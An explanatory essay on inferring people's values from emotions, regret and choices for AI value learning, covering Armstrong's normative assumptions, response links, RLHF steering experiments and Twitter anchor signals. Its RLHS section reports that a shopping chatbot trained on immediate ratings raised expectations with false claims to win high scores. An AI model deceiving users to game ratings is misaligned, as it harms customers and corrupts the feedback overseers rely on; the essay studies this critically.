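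The robot must also guess which options the person had. Jeon and colleagues point out that the spoken instruction "Do not go into the water" is consistent with a robot that never moves. Someone who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so, but the robot can work this out only if it knows what else the person might have said. The meaning of a facial expression also depends on the alternatives, since a faint smile means less from someone who could have grinned. When nobody observes the options directly, the robot may get them wrong and so infer the person's values less accurately. *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* calls this mismatch between the person's real options and the robot's assumptions choice set misspecification.

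The error can be large. If a smile is the only polite response to a host's tea, a guest always smiles, whatever they think of it, so the smile is no evidence that they like it. But an observer who believes the guest could also have grimaced will become 88 percent sure that the guest likes the tea.

### Thanks for an unwanted gift

The same thing happens with words. Someone who dislikes a jumper their aunt knitted for them may still thank her and say they love it. Armstrong proposes treating statements of regret and satisfaction as true, but then asks whether the person is speaking privately, whether a beloved but formal relative has just given them the present, and whether they are talking about that present at all. He concludes that how much a statement reveals depends on context in a complicated way.

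How much an emotional reaction reveals about someone's values also depends on the person. A commenter on Armstrong's proposal imagined a "hyperregret disorder" in which someone regrets every choice they make. Such a person regrets good and bad decisions equally often, so their regret is not evidence that a decision was bad. An observer who took each regret at face value would conclude that the person had never done anything they wanted to do.

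The obvious repair is to trust what people say except in certain listed circumstances, but the list removes the help that simplicity could otherwise give. Simplicity doesn't help with choices alone, because a sensible pair of values and rationality is almost as short to describe as its reversal. But Armstrong found that it does help once we assume that people's statements about their gifts are accurate. If someone consistently tries, over many occasions, to get the things they later say they are happy with, then "this person is rational" is a short explanation. An explanation on which the person is rational about some gifts and perverse about others is longer, because it has to specify which ones.

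Now suppose the same person warmly thanks relatives for ten presents that the person had tried hard to avoid. The person may be rational and have been insincere all ten times, or may have been sincere and wanted the presents, but had a planner that failed ten times. Both explanations need the same list of ten exceptions, so neither is shorter. A general rule about manners would shorten both lists by about the same amount, since "insincere when the giver is in the room" takes about as many words as "perverse when the giver is in the room".

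Armstrong accepts that adding "depending on the context" removes the benefit that simplicity had provided. He does not think this makes the approach hopeless, because assuming that stated regret is often correct still helps. But he thinks we would need a much more advanced understanding of regret to get more out of it.

### Asking people which regrets are sincere

We could try to get that understanding by asking someone whether they meant it when they thanked their aunt, or by asking a panel to sort a thousand apologies into sincere and insincere. But those answers would come from people too, as Armstrong points out about labels for lies in *Normative assumptions*. Someone who can mislead us about the jumper can also mislead us about whether they were telling the truth. And if other people do the labelling, we are using some people's biased opinions to judge the biased opinions of others.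 Asking about the labellers would raise the same problem again.

The questions may not have settled answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, criticises reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. It cites sixty years of research in which people answered questions without holding a genuine opinion, made up preferences on the spot from contextual cues, and understood identical questions differently. It argues that these failures are common in judgements about values. Someone asked whether they truly regret a career may therefore form a view because of the question, in which case even an honest answer would not report a view they already held.

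We can stop the regress by choosing one signal and trusting it. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, did this with millions of Twitter users. People like, share and reply to posts for many reasons, so Milli relied on a rare but strong signal like "don't show me this". Milli assumed that users gave this signal rationally, and used it to learn how their other behaviour related to what they valued. With emotions, we might trust the regrets that people confide to close friends, and use them to learn how to interpret the regrets they express in public. We could then interpret a great deal of behaviour with a single assumption, but we could not use the same data to check whether the confided regrets were accurate.

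Armstrong accepts the regress but denies that it matters much. In *Normative assumptions*, he says that everything people train an AI on is essentially human answers of some sort. People provide the data and the labels, adjust the system when they dislike the results, and judge which method performs better. Yet some methods work better than others, partly because human feedback is more useful for distinguishing between some categories than between others. He suspects that a machine that starts from categories such as shame and joy would be less likely to behave pathologically than one that drew its own categories from people's answers, and would generalise in ways people are more comfortable with. He also hopes that it could identify subconscious preferences that people would endorse if they knew about them.

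This is a sensible engineering argument, but making it means giving up the claim that emotions identify values without human interpretation. Its prediction is also hard to test on real values, because a test would need an independent record of what people value.

### Changing how people express their values

Researchers can avoid that difficulty by assigning the values themselves. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, W. Bradley Knox, Serena Booth and Peter Stone taught volunteers the scoring rules of a simple game about driving a delivery vehicle to its destination. They showed the volunteers pairs of short routes and asked which one they preferred. Because the volunteers had all learned the same scoring rules, the researchers could study how people turned those rules into stated preferences, and whether they could be led to do it differently.

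An algorithm that learns from such answers needs an assumption about what people are comparing. It could be the points scored along each route, or the performance loss, meaning how far the driver's decisions fall short of the best available ones. A route can score well through luck or a good starting position even though the driver chose badly, so the two assumptions can favour different routes.

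Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to steer people towards one comparison or the other by displaying the relevant number beside each route, training them to calculate it, or changing the wording of the question.

| Method | Target | Participants (steered, control) | Shift towards the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | points | 39, 42 | significant (p < 0.01) |
| Displaying the number | performance loss | 43, 42 | significant (p < 0.01) |
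| Training in the same game | points | 10, 10 | significant (p < 0.01) |
| Training in the same game | performance loss | 10, 10 | significant (p < 0.01) |
| Training in a different game | points | 10, 10 | significant (p < 0.01) |
| Training in a different game | performance loss | 10, 10 | none |
| Rewording the question | points | 9, 9 | small but significant (p < 0.05) |
| Rewording the question | performance loss | 9, 9 | slight, not significant |

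The control group in the rewording experiment answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people's answers towards points, while asking which path reflected better decision-making had no clear effect. In a further experiment, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. They asked one group of ten the decision-making question again and another group of ten "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to make the second group compare expected outcomes. Neither question moved people significantly towards its intended target, although the second unintentionally moved them significantly towards performance loss.

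The steering usually helped the algorithm too. In eight of the ten comparisons, including those with tunnels, the reward function learned from the steered answers led to near-optimal play more often than the one learned from the control group's. But in one of the others, training people to compare points changed their answers as intended and made the learned reward function worse. So an answer that fits the algorithm's assumption better is not always more informative.

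In these results, a small change of wording altered what people said even though the scoring rules stayed the same. Even in a simple game, then, how people express their values depends on the circumstances, which supports the view that an emotional expression needs interpreting. But people can also learn to express themselves in a form that an observer knows how to interpret, and this may be easier than modelling every other way they might express themselves. For example, an interviewer could teach people to say separately whether they regret an outcome and whether they regret the decision that led to it, and could expect clearer answers.

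The evidence for this is still thin. Most of the groups were tiny, and the volunteers were judging routes in a game, so they had no reason to hide a preference or feel ashamed of one. Such training might improve what people say about their regrets but would probably have little effect on whether they blush. Earlier studies that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite found that people adjust their judgements when they believe a machine will learn from them, sometimes overriding their own view to teach it the norms they want it to have. People might adjust their expressions of regret in the same way if they knew a machine was learning from them.

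## The assumption that breaks the symmetry

The two positions so far disagree less than they seem to. An observer cannot learn from a grimace alone how to interpret it, but an observer who has fixed the response link beforehand can use the grimace to distinguish a reward function from its negative. How much more the observer can infer depends on exactly what they assume, and Armstrong's example of the sword and the iPhone is small enough to check by hand.

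### The sword and the iPhone

A coin toss decided which of the two gifts the person received. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong gives this person a reward function built from four weights, any of which can be negative.

| Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|
| α | how much more the person values getting the sword than getting the iPhone |
| β | how much more they value saying "happy" than saying "unhappy", whatever the gift |
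| γ | the extra value of saying "happy" rather than "unhappy" when the gift is the sword |
| δ | the extra value of saying "happy" rather than "unhappy" when the gift is the iPhone |

The person says "happy" after getting the sword and "unhappy" after getting the iPhone. Suppose they are rational. When they have the sword, saying "happy" is worth β + γ more than saying "unhappy", and they do say it, so β + γ ≥ 0. When they have the iPhone, saying "happy" is worth β + δ more, and they don't say it, so β + δ ≤ 0. Together these give

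γ ≥ −β ≥ δ

An anti-rational person says whatever is worth less to them, which reverses both inequalities:

γ ≤ −β ≤ δ

For example, if β = 0.2, γ = 0.5 and δ = −0.6, saying "happy" is worth 0.7 more than saying "unhappy" with the sword and 0.4 less with the iPhone. A rational person with these weights would say what we heard, and so would an anti-rational person with all the weights reversed.

Neither condition mentions α, because the coin chose the gift.

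Armstrong now adds the normative assumption that the statement is accurate. Someone who says they are happy with the sword and unhappy with the iPhone values the sword at least as much, so α ≥ 0. This allows a tie, which we can ignore from here on. The assumption removes the iPhone-lover from each pair of opposite explanations, which breaks the negation symmetry, so the observer now knows which gift the person prefers.

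The observer still doesn't know whether the person is rational. An anti-rational person who wants the sword also fits the observations, as long as the speech weights satisfy the second set of inequalities. This person wants to lie by saying they are unhappy with the sword and happy with the iPhone, but they "spectacularly" mess up the attempt, as Armstrong puts it, and tell the truth.

### Trying to get the sword

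To learn about the planner, we need to see the person try to get something. Suppose they can press either a button that makes the chance of the sword 80 percent or one that makes it 20 percent. Pressing the first is worth 0.6 × α more than pressing the second. The person presses the first button and afterwards says the same things as before.

If one planner governs both acting and speaking, we can conclude that the person is rational, because we know from the statement that they want the sword, and they acted to get it. But people can be good at getting what they want and bad at talking about it, or the reverse. If the planner can be rational or anti-rational separately for acting and for speaking, four explanations fit.

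| Explanation | Gift wanted | Acting | Speaking | Fits "the statement is accurate" | Fits "one planner for both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere sword-lover | sword | rational | rational | yes | yes |
| Sword-lover who tries to lie and fails | sword | rational | anti-rational | yes | no |
| iPhone-lover who presses the wrong button and lies successfully | iPhone | anti-rational | rational | no | no |
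| iPhone-lover who presses the wrong button and fails to tell the truth | iPhone | anti-rational | anti-rational | no | yes |

If we assume only that the statement is accurate, both sword-lovers remain possible. If we assume only that one planner governs both activities, the sincere sword-lover remains possible, but so does the exact opposite, the iPhone-lover who gets everything wrong. Only the sincere sword-lover satisfies both assumptions.

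Under these two assumptions, the answer still depends on what the person does and says. If they had pressed the button that made the sword less likely, and then said they were happy with it, we would have concluded that they were anti-rational throughout. The assumptions make behaviour evidence about rationality, which it could not be by itself.

Armstrong lets the preference for simple explanations favour the single planner instead of simply stipulating it, because a strict stipulation can contradict the accuracy assumption. For example, a person might go through ten such draws for different gifts. Nine times they try to get the thing they later say they are happy with. The tenth time they try to avoid a guitar, get it anyway and say they are delighted. If the statement is accurate, trying to avoid the guitar was a mistake. If the planner is rational without exception, the person did not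 want the guitar and the statement is false.

An observer who wants to find people's mistakes therefore has to assume that the planner occasionally makes them, and trust a person's delight more than what the person attempted. The guitar is the kind of case we wanted emotions to help with, but the result there depends entirely on which assumption the observer is more willing to give up.

### Someone who would have done the same anyway

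Besides the rational and anti-rational planners, we have to reconsider the indifferent planner, which produces the same button press and the same words whatever the person values. Without the accuracy assumption, it fits a person who wants the sword, one who wants the iPhone and one who doesn't care. With the assumption, it fits only α ≥ 0, which means the person either wants the sword or doesn't care.

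Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule this one out, because the indifferent planner with a reward function of zero was already among the simplest pairs, and adding "wants the sword" makes it only slightly more complex. The person wants the sword under both remaining explanations, but in one they pressed the button because they wanted it, and in the other they would have pressed it regardless. That is enough for a helper who only has to buy a present, since the sword is right either way, but it doesn't establish whether the person is any good at getting what they want.

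The indifferent planner that fits Armstrong's assumption is odd, though, because if the person would have said "happy" whatever they valued, their statement is accurate only by luck. The assumption allows for luck because it concerns only what this person said about these gifts. A response link is a stronger assumption because it also specifies what someone with different values would have said or felt. This rules out a planner that is indifferent about speech, but not one that is indifferent only about the buttons.

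### When the observer knows the response link

We can now state the condition more generally. Let R(x) be the value of an outcome x, and let the response link f turn this value into a signal:

signal(x) = f(R(x))

Suppose the observer knows f, and f is strictly increasing, so a higher value always produces a stronger signal. The observer can then invert f to work out each value from its signal.

Suppose the café's customers rate their drinks from 0 to 10, and the link is f(v) = 5 + 5v. A customer who rates tea 8 and coffee 4 values them at 0.6 and −0.2. A customer with the opposite values would have given ratings of 2 and 6, so the ratings rule that customer out. The observer can now also identify mistakes. If this customer could have had either drink and ordered coffee, they chose the drink they value 0.8 less. The observer had to assume how the customer rates drinks, but not how well the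 customer chooses them.

The link between values and reactions has to be strictly increasing, which is impossible if people can only say "happy" or "unhappy". Suppose someone says "happy" only about drinks worth more than 0.5 to them. If they value tea at 0.2 and coffee at −0.2, they will say "unhappy" about both, and so will someone with the opposite values. A higher value never produces a less happy reaction here, but the reactions still don't distinguish the two people.

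If the observer doesn't know whether ratings rise or fall with value, the symmetry returns in the link between them, as it did with the speller's blush. The ratings of 8 and 4 also fit f(v) = 5 − 5v, which would mean the customer values tea at −0.6 and coffee at 0.2. The orders fit too if the planner is also reversed.

One clear case could settle the direction. When Armstrong argued in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* that observation alone allows any values, a commenter replied that some are easy to rule out. The commenter had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, which seemed reason enough to discard any reward function on which they had wanted to stab themselves. Armstrong answered that a fact like this provides at most one bit of information, enough to answer one yes-or-no question, and that a huge number of wrong reward functions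 would remain.

However, one bit of information is enough to settle the direction of a response link. If we assume that cutting a finger is bad for a person, and they wince when they do it, then wincing is a sign of something bad. We can then interpret all their other winces, provided that the link has the same direction in every case.

The link between reactions and values may not run the same way in every situation. Armstrong notes in *Why we need a theory of human values* that people deliberately seek out nostalgia and fear, for instance by going to scary films. Someone who screams in a cinema may be enjoying themselves, while someone who screams in a dark car park probably isn't. If we see only screams and smiles, and the link can run either way in each situation, we can fit any pattern of likes and dislikes by choosing the direction each time. One reaction in each of ten situations would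 fit 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. To choose between them we would need ten bits instead of one, which amounts to saying in advance whether the person liked each outcome.

A rule for when the direction changes would help, but such rules are hard to write, as the example of polite thanks showed. Armstrong suggests learning part of the rule from cases where researchers can check the truth. People often hesitate or grimace when they lie about facts. In *Using lying to detect human values*, he proposes training a machine to recognise factual lies and then running it on statements about values. This relies on the normative assumption that lying about values resembles lying about facts. The advantage is that researchers could learn most of the link from data and would need to assume only the step from facts to values. One commenter objected that people who claim values they plainly lack mostly believe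 what they are saying. An unkind person who sincerely believes they are kind would show no signs of lying.

### What a known link leaves open

Even an observer who knows f exactly will not learn everything about the reward function:

- **Outcomes that stir no feeling.** A customer who never tries the coffee has no reaction to it. A parent may care a great deal about what happens to their children after the parent's own death, but will not be there to feel anything about it. They may have feelings when they imagine it, but a link from imagined outcomes to feelings is a further assumption.
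- **Scale.** An observer who knows only that f is increasing can rank the outcomes but can't say how far apart they are. Choices won't fully repair this. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, even a perfectly rational agent behaves the same way if we multiply all its rewards by a positive number. Two customers who both rate tea 8 may therefore value it very differently, which matters to a helper with only one cup left.
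- **What the feeling is about.** A person may be happy with the sword because of who gave it to them, or because it spares them from learning to use a new phone. The link gives the value of the whole situation, and the observer has to divide it among the parts. Some feelings may also track how an outcome compares with what the person expected, in which case f needs the expectation as well as the value.
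- **The planner for other values.** Knowing R tells the observer how well the person pursues the things they value now. It doesn't show how well they would pursue something else if their values changed.

The first gap is the most serious for the larger question, because many of the decisions people most want help with have outcomes they have never experienced. We can learn from someone's feelings about tea and coffee that they order badly in cafés. We could extend that conclusion to their pension choices by assuming that they use the same planner for both, but people may well be better at choosing drinks than pensions.

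### A short assumption and a complicated answer

These gaps may suggest that a useful normative assumption would have to be enormously long. Armstrong made a similar point in his reply to the commenter about the knife, saying that converging on a reasonable reward function takes a huge amount of information and that adding clear examples one by one would amount to writing the reward function by hand.

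But the information can come from the person instead of the assumption. Suppose someone has had a million different experiences. Writing down how much they value each one may take a million numbers, but the assumption "the warmer the feeling, the higher the value" takes a few words. If the assumption is good, an observer with access to the person's feelings can use it to work out the million numbers.

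For an artificial agent whose program we can read, the assumption is a short search of that program for two parts. The first takes a history of events and returns a number. The second takes the first part and the history, and returns an action. If the search finds both parts and verifies that the agent always chooses its actions by running the second part on the first, it returns the first part as the agent's reward function. Otherwise it returns a reward function of zero. The search stays the same length however complicated the agent's reward function is, so a short assumption can in principle select a long and intricate set of values.

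The search works only if the agent has a separate part that holds its values and the observer can examine the agent's workings as well as its behaviour. Even then, it cannot succeed with every program, because Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can always work out what an arbitrary program does. A programmer can also disguise the two parts. If we ran the search on a human brain, it would find no match and report zero. A search that worked on people would need to contain far more information about how human minds work. It could still be much shorter than the values it found, since its results for anything other than a human wouldn't matter.

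The search also needs a convention for which numbers are good, as a commenter called Veedrac showed in a discussion of *It is perfectly valid for programmers to use their own assumptions*. A chess program that gives good positions high numbers and looks for the highest will play the same moves if the signs of its numbers are flipped and it looks for the lowest. If the flipped program runs on a computer that uses the opposite electrical code for plus and minus, the same wires light up in the same pattern as when the original runs on an ordinary computer. Someone inspecting the wires could therefore find the part that stores the values and still not know whether a pattern meant a good position or a bad one.

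Armstrong replied that concerns like this are why we have to work out what the symbols inside a person's head stand for. Even with complete access to someone's feelings, an observer who finds the pattern of brain activity that accompanies every wince still has to decide, or discover, that the pattern is bad.

### Definition or discovery

The deepest disagreement about the response link is whether we discover it or decide it. If we discover it, the link is a fact about people, which an observer can guess correctly or incorrectly. Armstrong thinks the link is part of the definition of a person's reward function, because no observation could support such an assumption. On his view, there is no true reward function for us to discover. In *Normative assumptions*, he says that the assumption about regret is neither correct nor incorrect in itself, and that we should instead ask whether it defines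 human values in a way we find acceptable.

Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, compares this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can predict an object by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This works well for a program that plays Go. Armstrong's observer also attributes desires, but in order to satisfy them. Success at either aim doesn't guarantee success at the other. Armstrong imagines a superintelligent machine that predicts and manipulates people perfectly and still concludes that they are fully rational, and he writes that it "would not be wrong".

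Armstrong argues that people find this hard to believe because they all interpret one another in much the same way. Each person has a model of their own values, and humans evolved to use that model to understand others too. The resulting judgements are quick and widely shared, so they feel like facts. Armstrong compares them to the idea that a storm means Thor is angry. This idea seems simple to people because they can draw on their own minds, but specifying it from scratch would take a far longer description than the equations of electromagnetism.

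One commenter on *Normative assumptions* remarked that this assumes there are no objective facts about value, and that a realist, who thinks there are, could accept the rest of the argument. For a realist, the response link is a hypothesis that is true or false, even if behaviour can't confirm it.

Veedrac defended a view of this sort in the comments on *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. A temperature scale can give hotter things higher numbers or lower ones, and neither kind of scale is simpler. Anders Celsius's original scale put boiling water at 0 and freezing water at 100, but boiling water is hotter whichever scale we use. In Veedrac's view, the negation symmetry likewise shows only that we can write down a person's preferences in two ways, not that the preferences are a matter of interpretation.

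The comparison is a good one, but it also shows that the observer lacks an independent check. We can check which way a thermometer runs by dipping it in ice and then in hot water, because we can tell these apart by touch. Veedrac thinks we know which of our mental states are good or bad in a similarly direct way. If misery is bad in itself, and people avoid it for that reason, a machine that understood what misery is like would not need to assume that it is bad. Learning this might be extremely hard for a machine, but it would not be impossible in the way that learning values from behaviour alone is.

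Armstrong agrees that people avoid misery because it is bad, but he says the original problem remains, since they might be avoiding misery by accident while trying to avoid its opposite. He denies that an outside observer would have to attribute any particular preferences to us, and he thinks it is enough that we can attribute them to ourselves. Veedrac acknowledges that if some states are bad in themselves, something has to explain why evolution produced animals that avoid them rather than seek them out. Veedrac thinks the match can't be a coincidence but has no explanation for it.

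If Veedrac is right, the realist has shown that the quality of an experience determines whether it is good or bad. That would be progress, because it would rule out a person for whom agony is pleasant, but it would not show that people value outcomes according to how those outcomes feel. The audience at a scary film pays for an unpleasant feeling, and someone can regret a day off that was good for them. The realist still needs to explain how feelings relate to the rest of what people care about.

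Armstrong's view has a different weakness. He considers a definition that treats stated regret as accurate only partly acceptable, because people sometimes say they are happy with presents they dislike. To call that a defect, he needs another standard for what the person wanted. He would presumably appeal to our other shared judgements about people, while a realist would say the standard is simply what the person wanted.

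In everyday cases the two standards agree, so engineers could build in the same response link whichever view they held. Armstrong accepts this practice for labelling clickbait, which he roughly defines as something a person is likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see. Programmers have to label it using their own assumptions, which he thinks is largely fine because people make such similar assumptions about one another.

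The disagreement matters more in unfamiliar situations. In *Why we need a theory of human values*, Armstrong imagines a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms. Its residents can use temperature, cloud cover or air pressure interchangeably to tell which it is. If it rains, these measures no longer agree. He expects something similar if advanced AI puts people in radically new circumstances, where their regrets might conflict with their statements. He argues that we would first need a theory defining what human values are in such circumstances, so asking which of the two to follow would be the wrong question.

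A commenter asked why we couldn't give a group of idealised people time to work out what human values fundamentally are. Armstrong replied that we can already foresee ways for this to go wrong, such as harmful social pressure within the group, so the group's answer can't serve as the definition. A realist could agree about the danger but would describe it as a risk of getting the answer wrong. For a realist, a better understanding of feelings might one day show that we had a response link backwards, whereas for Armstrong it could at most lead us to adopt a different definition.

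## Weighing regret and happiness against choices

An observer who has fixed the response link knows which option a feeling favours. But feelings, like choices, are sometimes mistaken, so when someone chooses one option and later wishes they had chosen another, the observer still has to decide how much to trust the choice and how much to trust the regret.

Suppose a person picks option A over option B and then regrets it. Before the choice, an observer thought each option equally likely to be the better one for this person. People pick the better option 80 percent of the time, their later feelings are right about which option was better 70 percent of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. If A is better, the chance that someone picks it and then regrets it is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If B is better, the chance is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The probability that A is better is therefore 0.24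 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63 percent, despite the regret. If feelings are right 90 percent of the time, the two chances are 0.08 and 0.18, and the probability that A is better falls to 31 percent. When the starting odds are even, the observer should trust whichever is more reliable, the choice or the later feeling.

Reversing both reliabilities changes the conclusion. Suppose choices are right only 20 percent of the time and feelings only 30 percent. The chance of picking A and regretting it is now 0.14 if A is better and 0.24 if B is better, the reverse of the earlier values. What the observer saw is therefore exactly as likely as before, but the probability that A is better drops from 63 to 37 percent. This is the negation symmetry again, with the reliability of choices describing the planner and the reliability of feelings describing the response link.

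### Learning the reliabilities from many people

We could try to learn the reliabilities by watching many people choose between A and B. There are five things to find out:

- how often A is the better option
- how often people pick A when it is better, and how often when it is worse
- how often their later feelings favour A when it is better, and how often when it is worse

The observer can sort people into four groups by what they picked and whether they regretted it. The shares of people in these groups add up to one, so only three are independent, which is too few to determine five unknowns.

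Simplifying the problem does not help enough. Suppose each option is better for half the people, and choices and feelings are each as reliable when A is better as when B is. Two unknowns remain, but the only informative number left is how often choices and feelings agree. If they agree 62 percent of the time, all of these accounts fit:

| Choices right | Feelings right | Chance that A is better when someone picks it and regrets it |
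|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62% | 100% |
| 80% | 70% | 63% |
| 70% | 80% | 37% |
| 62% | 100% | 0% |

No one in this table is anti-rational, so an observer who rules out anti-rational planners still cannot tell whether regretted choices are never mistakes or always mistakes. Armstrong assumes that stated regret is accurate, which amounts to choosing the bottom row.

A third signal can provide enough information to find the unknowns. Suppose the observer also asks everyone a year later which option was better for them. This adds two unknowns, for a total of seven. The three signals together divide people into eight groups, whose shares provide seven independent numbers. Statisticians call this kind of problem latent class analysis because it sorts people into classes that nobody can observe directly.

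In the simplified case we can do the calculation by hand. Let x be twice the reliability of choices minus one, so that x is 1 for a perfect signal, 0 for a coin toss and −1 for one that is always wrong. Define y in the same way for regret and z for the later report. If the errors are unrelated, twice the rate at which two signals agree, minus one, equals the product of their scores. Suppose choices agree with regret 62 percent of the time and with the later report 74 percent of the time, while regret agrees with the later report 66 percent of the time. Then

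xy = 0.24, xz = 0.48, yz = 0.32

and so x² = (0.24 × 0.48) / 0.32 = 0.36. If x is 0.6, choices are right 80 percent of the time, regret 70 percent and the later report 90 percent. But x could also be −0.6, which would make the three figures 20, 30 and 10 percent. One overall reversal remains, and a single modest assumption would remove it, for instance that people choose the better option more often than not.

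This puts the observer in a much better position than two signals did, but only if the errors are unrelated once we know which option is better. Errors in choices and feelings are usually related. A false belief that a drink is healthy may lead someone to order it, feel glad about it and recommend it a year later. People also like to appear consistent, and someone who has said they regret something may repeat it out of habit.

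Related errors can badly mislead an observer who assumes they are unrelated. Suppose choices are right 80 percent of the time and regret 70 percent, but everyone's later report repeats what they said about regret. Regret and the report then always agree, and each agrees with choices 62 percent of the time. The same calculation gives x² = (0.24 × 0.24) / 1, so choices appear to be right 62 percent of the time and regret appears to be right every time. These estimates are wrong because the observer 

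treats the later report as independent confirmation of regret.

### Trusting one signal in advance

The assumption of unrelated errors failed badly when Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) tried it on Twitter data in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. They used clicks, replies and other behaviour to estimate whether users valued the tweets Twitter notified them about. When they assumed that these behaviours were unrelated once value was fixed, almost every estimated probability came out negative, and they had to replace the negative values with zero.

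Their solution was to trust one strong signal in advance, as Milli's later work on diverse signals also did. They called this signal an anchor variable and chose the "See less often" button, assuming that nobody presses it on a notification they value. The anchor must carry information about value whatever else the user has done, and it must not influence the other behaviours. Pressing the button must also be equally strong evidence whether or not the user opened the notification first.

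For choices and regret, an anchor fixes how often regret is right, which removes two of the five unknowns. If choices and regret agree 62 percent of the time, an observer who assumes that regret is right 70 percent of the time will conclude that choices are right 80 percent of the time, while one who assumes 90 percent for regret will get 65 percent for choices. If someone picks A and regrets it, the first observer will put the probability that A is the better option at 63 percent and the second will put it at 17 percent, even though both have used the same data correctly.

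Milli and colleagues also had to supply several figures. They assumed that users valued half of all notifications. To estimate how often people click on things they value, they compared notifications sent at random with notifications chosen by an algorithm. They assumed that people valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. They call this method rough and say it needs care, because people may click on notifications from an algorithm built to attract clicks for reasons other than value.

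The model also needed a map of which behaviours affect which others. Without a link from opening a notification to pressing "See less often", it gave the strange result that most behaviours appeared to be signs that the user did not value the tweet. The researchers realised that people often open a notification to find out whether they want it, and only then press the button. Once they added this link, a click raised the probability that the user valued the tweet from 50 to 65 percent, watching a video raised it to 77 percent and replying raised it to 93 percent.

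The same problem would arise in a café. Customers have to taste a drink before they can regret it, so an observer who ignored this might mistake tasting for a sign of dislike. But the repair also shows how much judgement the method needs. The researchers recognised the faulty model because its results contradicted what they already believed about clicks and replies, and they judged the corrected one by the same beliefs. They say openly that the anchor and the map give "value" its meaning. They also rejected the "favourite" button as an anchor because people use it to bookmark tweets or end conversations, so it doesn't always show that they liked the tweet.

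### Ratings before and after the outcome

How someone feels about a decision after living with it seems a natural basis for judging it, since they know more by then than when they made it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that give shopping advice. When customers rate the advice immediately, their ratings depend on what they expect from the product, and a chatbot can raise those expectations with false claims.

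The researchers recruited 200 people to act as shoppers and gave them requirements, such as a television with 8K resolution. The participants could not see the products' features, so they had to ask a chatbot. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on ratings made after a simulated outcome. Another language model had supplied the training ratings. The participants rated the service, and those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and the buyers decided whether to keep or return the product.

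| Measure | Chatbot that learned from immediate ratings | Chatbot that learned from hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (product returned) | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price the participant paid. The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, although one had served people much worse. Among users of the chatbot that had learned from immediate ratings, those ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

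This is good evidence that a later rating can be more accurate than an earlier one, because the researchers had set the requirements and knew who had bought the right product. But it is an easy test of hindsight. Before their second rating, participants learned whether the product met the requirement, which largely determined the utility score. People looking back on a marriage or a career are not given that kind of information. Returning a television is also a narrow form of regret, with little of the self-blame that can make regret misleading.

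Like regret about an outcome, a hindsight rating can make bad luck look like a bad decision. Liang and colleagues partly avoid this problem in training because their method samples many possible outcomes and improves the average rating across them. A person looking back on a real decision can judge it only by the outcome that happened.

Their method also simulates outcomes independently of what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot cannot make the results more favourable by lying, although the simulation may still be wrong. People judging their own past choices lack this protection, because the hopes or excuses that led to a choice can also shape how they remember it.

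### Why choices never show which situation is better

So far we have treated a person's choices and feelings as evidence of which option is better for them. But a person may also have feelings about having to choose, so a choice and a feeling can conflict without either being wrong.

*Choices, situations, and happiness* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) describes someone who always chooses candy over an apple. Suppose the candy gives them a happiness of 2 and choosing the apple instead would give them 1. If the apple were the only thing on offer, it might give them 3, because nothing would tempt them, or it might give them 0. The person behaves the same way in either case, so an observer cannot tell from their choices whether removing the candy would make them better off.

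Asking the person to choose between the two menus may not help, because they may find it humiliating to remove the candy just to stop themselves eating it. They would then keep it on the menu whenever the decision was theirs, yet still be happier if someone else had removed it.

Kőszegi and Rabin prove that this problem is completely general. Let h(x|X) be the person's happiness when they choose x from the set of options X. A rational person's choice from X shows which option in X has the highest h, but not how h compares between sets. Adding any constant to the happiness of every option in one set would not change what the person chooses from it. Any set could therefore be the one that makes the person happiest, whatever they choose and however many choices we observe. The observer here already assumes perfect rationality, so ruling out the anti-rational planner would not help.

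Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that satisfaction with an outcome doesn't depend on what else was available. Kőszegi and Rabin consider this reasonable in many cases, and common sense is enough to reject their most extreme example, in which a person would be happiest with an early and painful death as their only option. The assumption is riskier when people care about how they treat others. In experiments, most people would rather take $11 and give a stranger $25 than have both receive $10. They might still mind getting less than the stranger, even though their choice seems to show otherwise. They might be happier if someone gave both of them $10, but refuse to choose that outcome because they would feel bad about costing the stranger $15. In surveys, people do report less satisfaction with a settlement when the other side gets more. These reports need not conflict with the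 choices, since they concern different situations.

### Finding mistakes through bets

Choices can still reveal both preferences and mistakes if we add an assumption about something simpler. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine a person who bets on coin tosses and assume the person values money equally whichever side comes up.

After three heads in a row, the person chooses a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails over one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. The chosen bet pays less on average if the coin is fair, so they must think that tails is due. After three tails, they make the opposite mistake. When they have seen no earlier tosses, they choose the bet that pays more on average.

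Now we offer the same person fruit. After three heads, they prefer a bet that gives four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that gives five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. They get one less piece of fruit either way. Since we know they expect tails, we can infer that they want oranges. An observer who assumed that the person understood coins would have to explain why they sometimes want less fruit.

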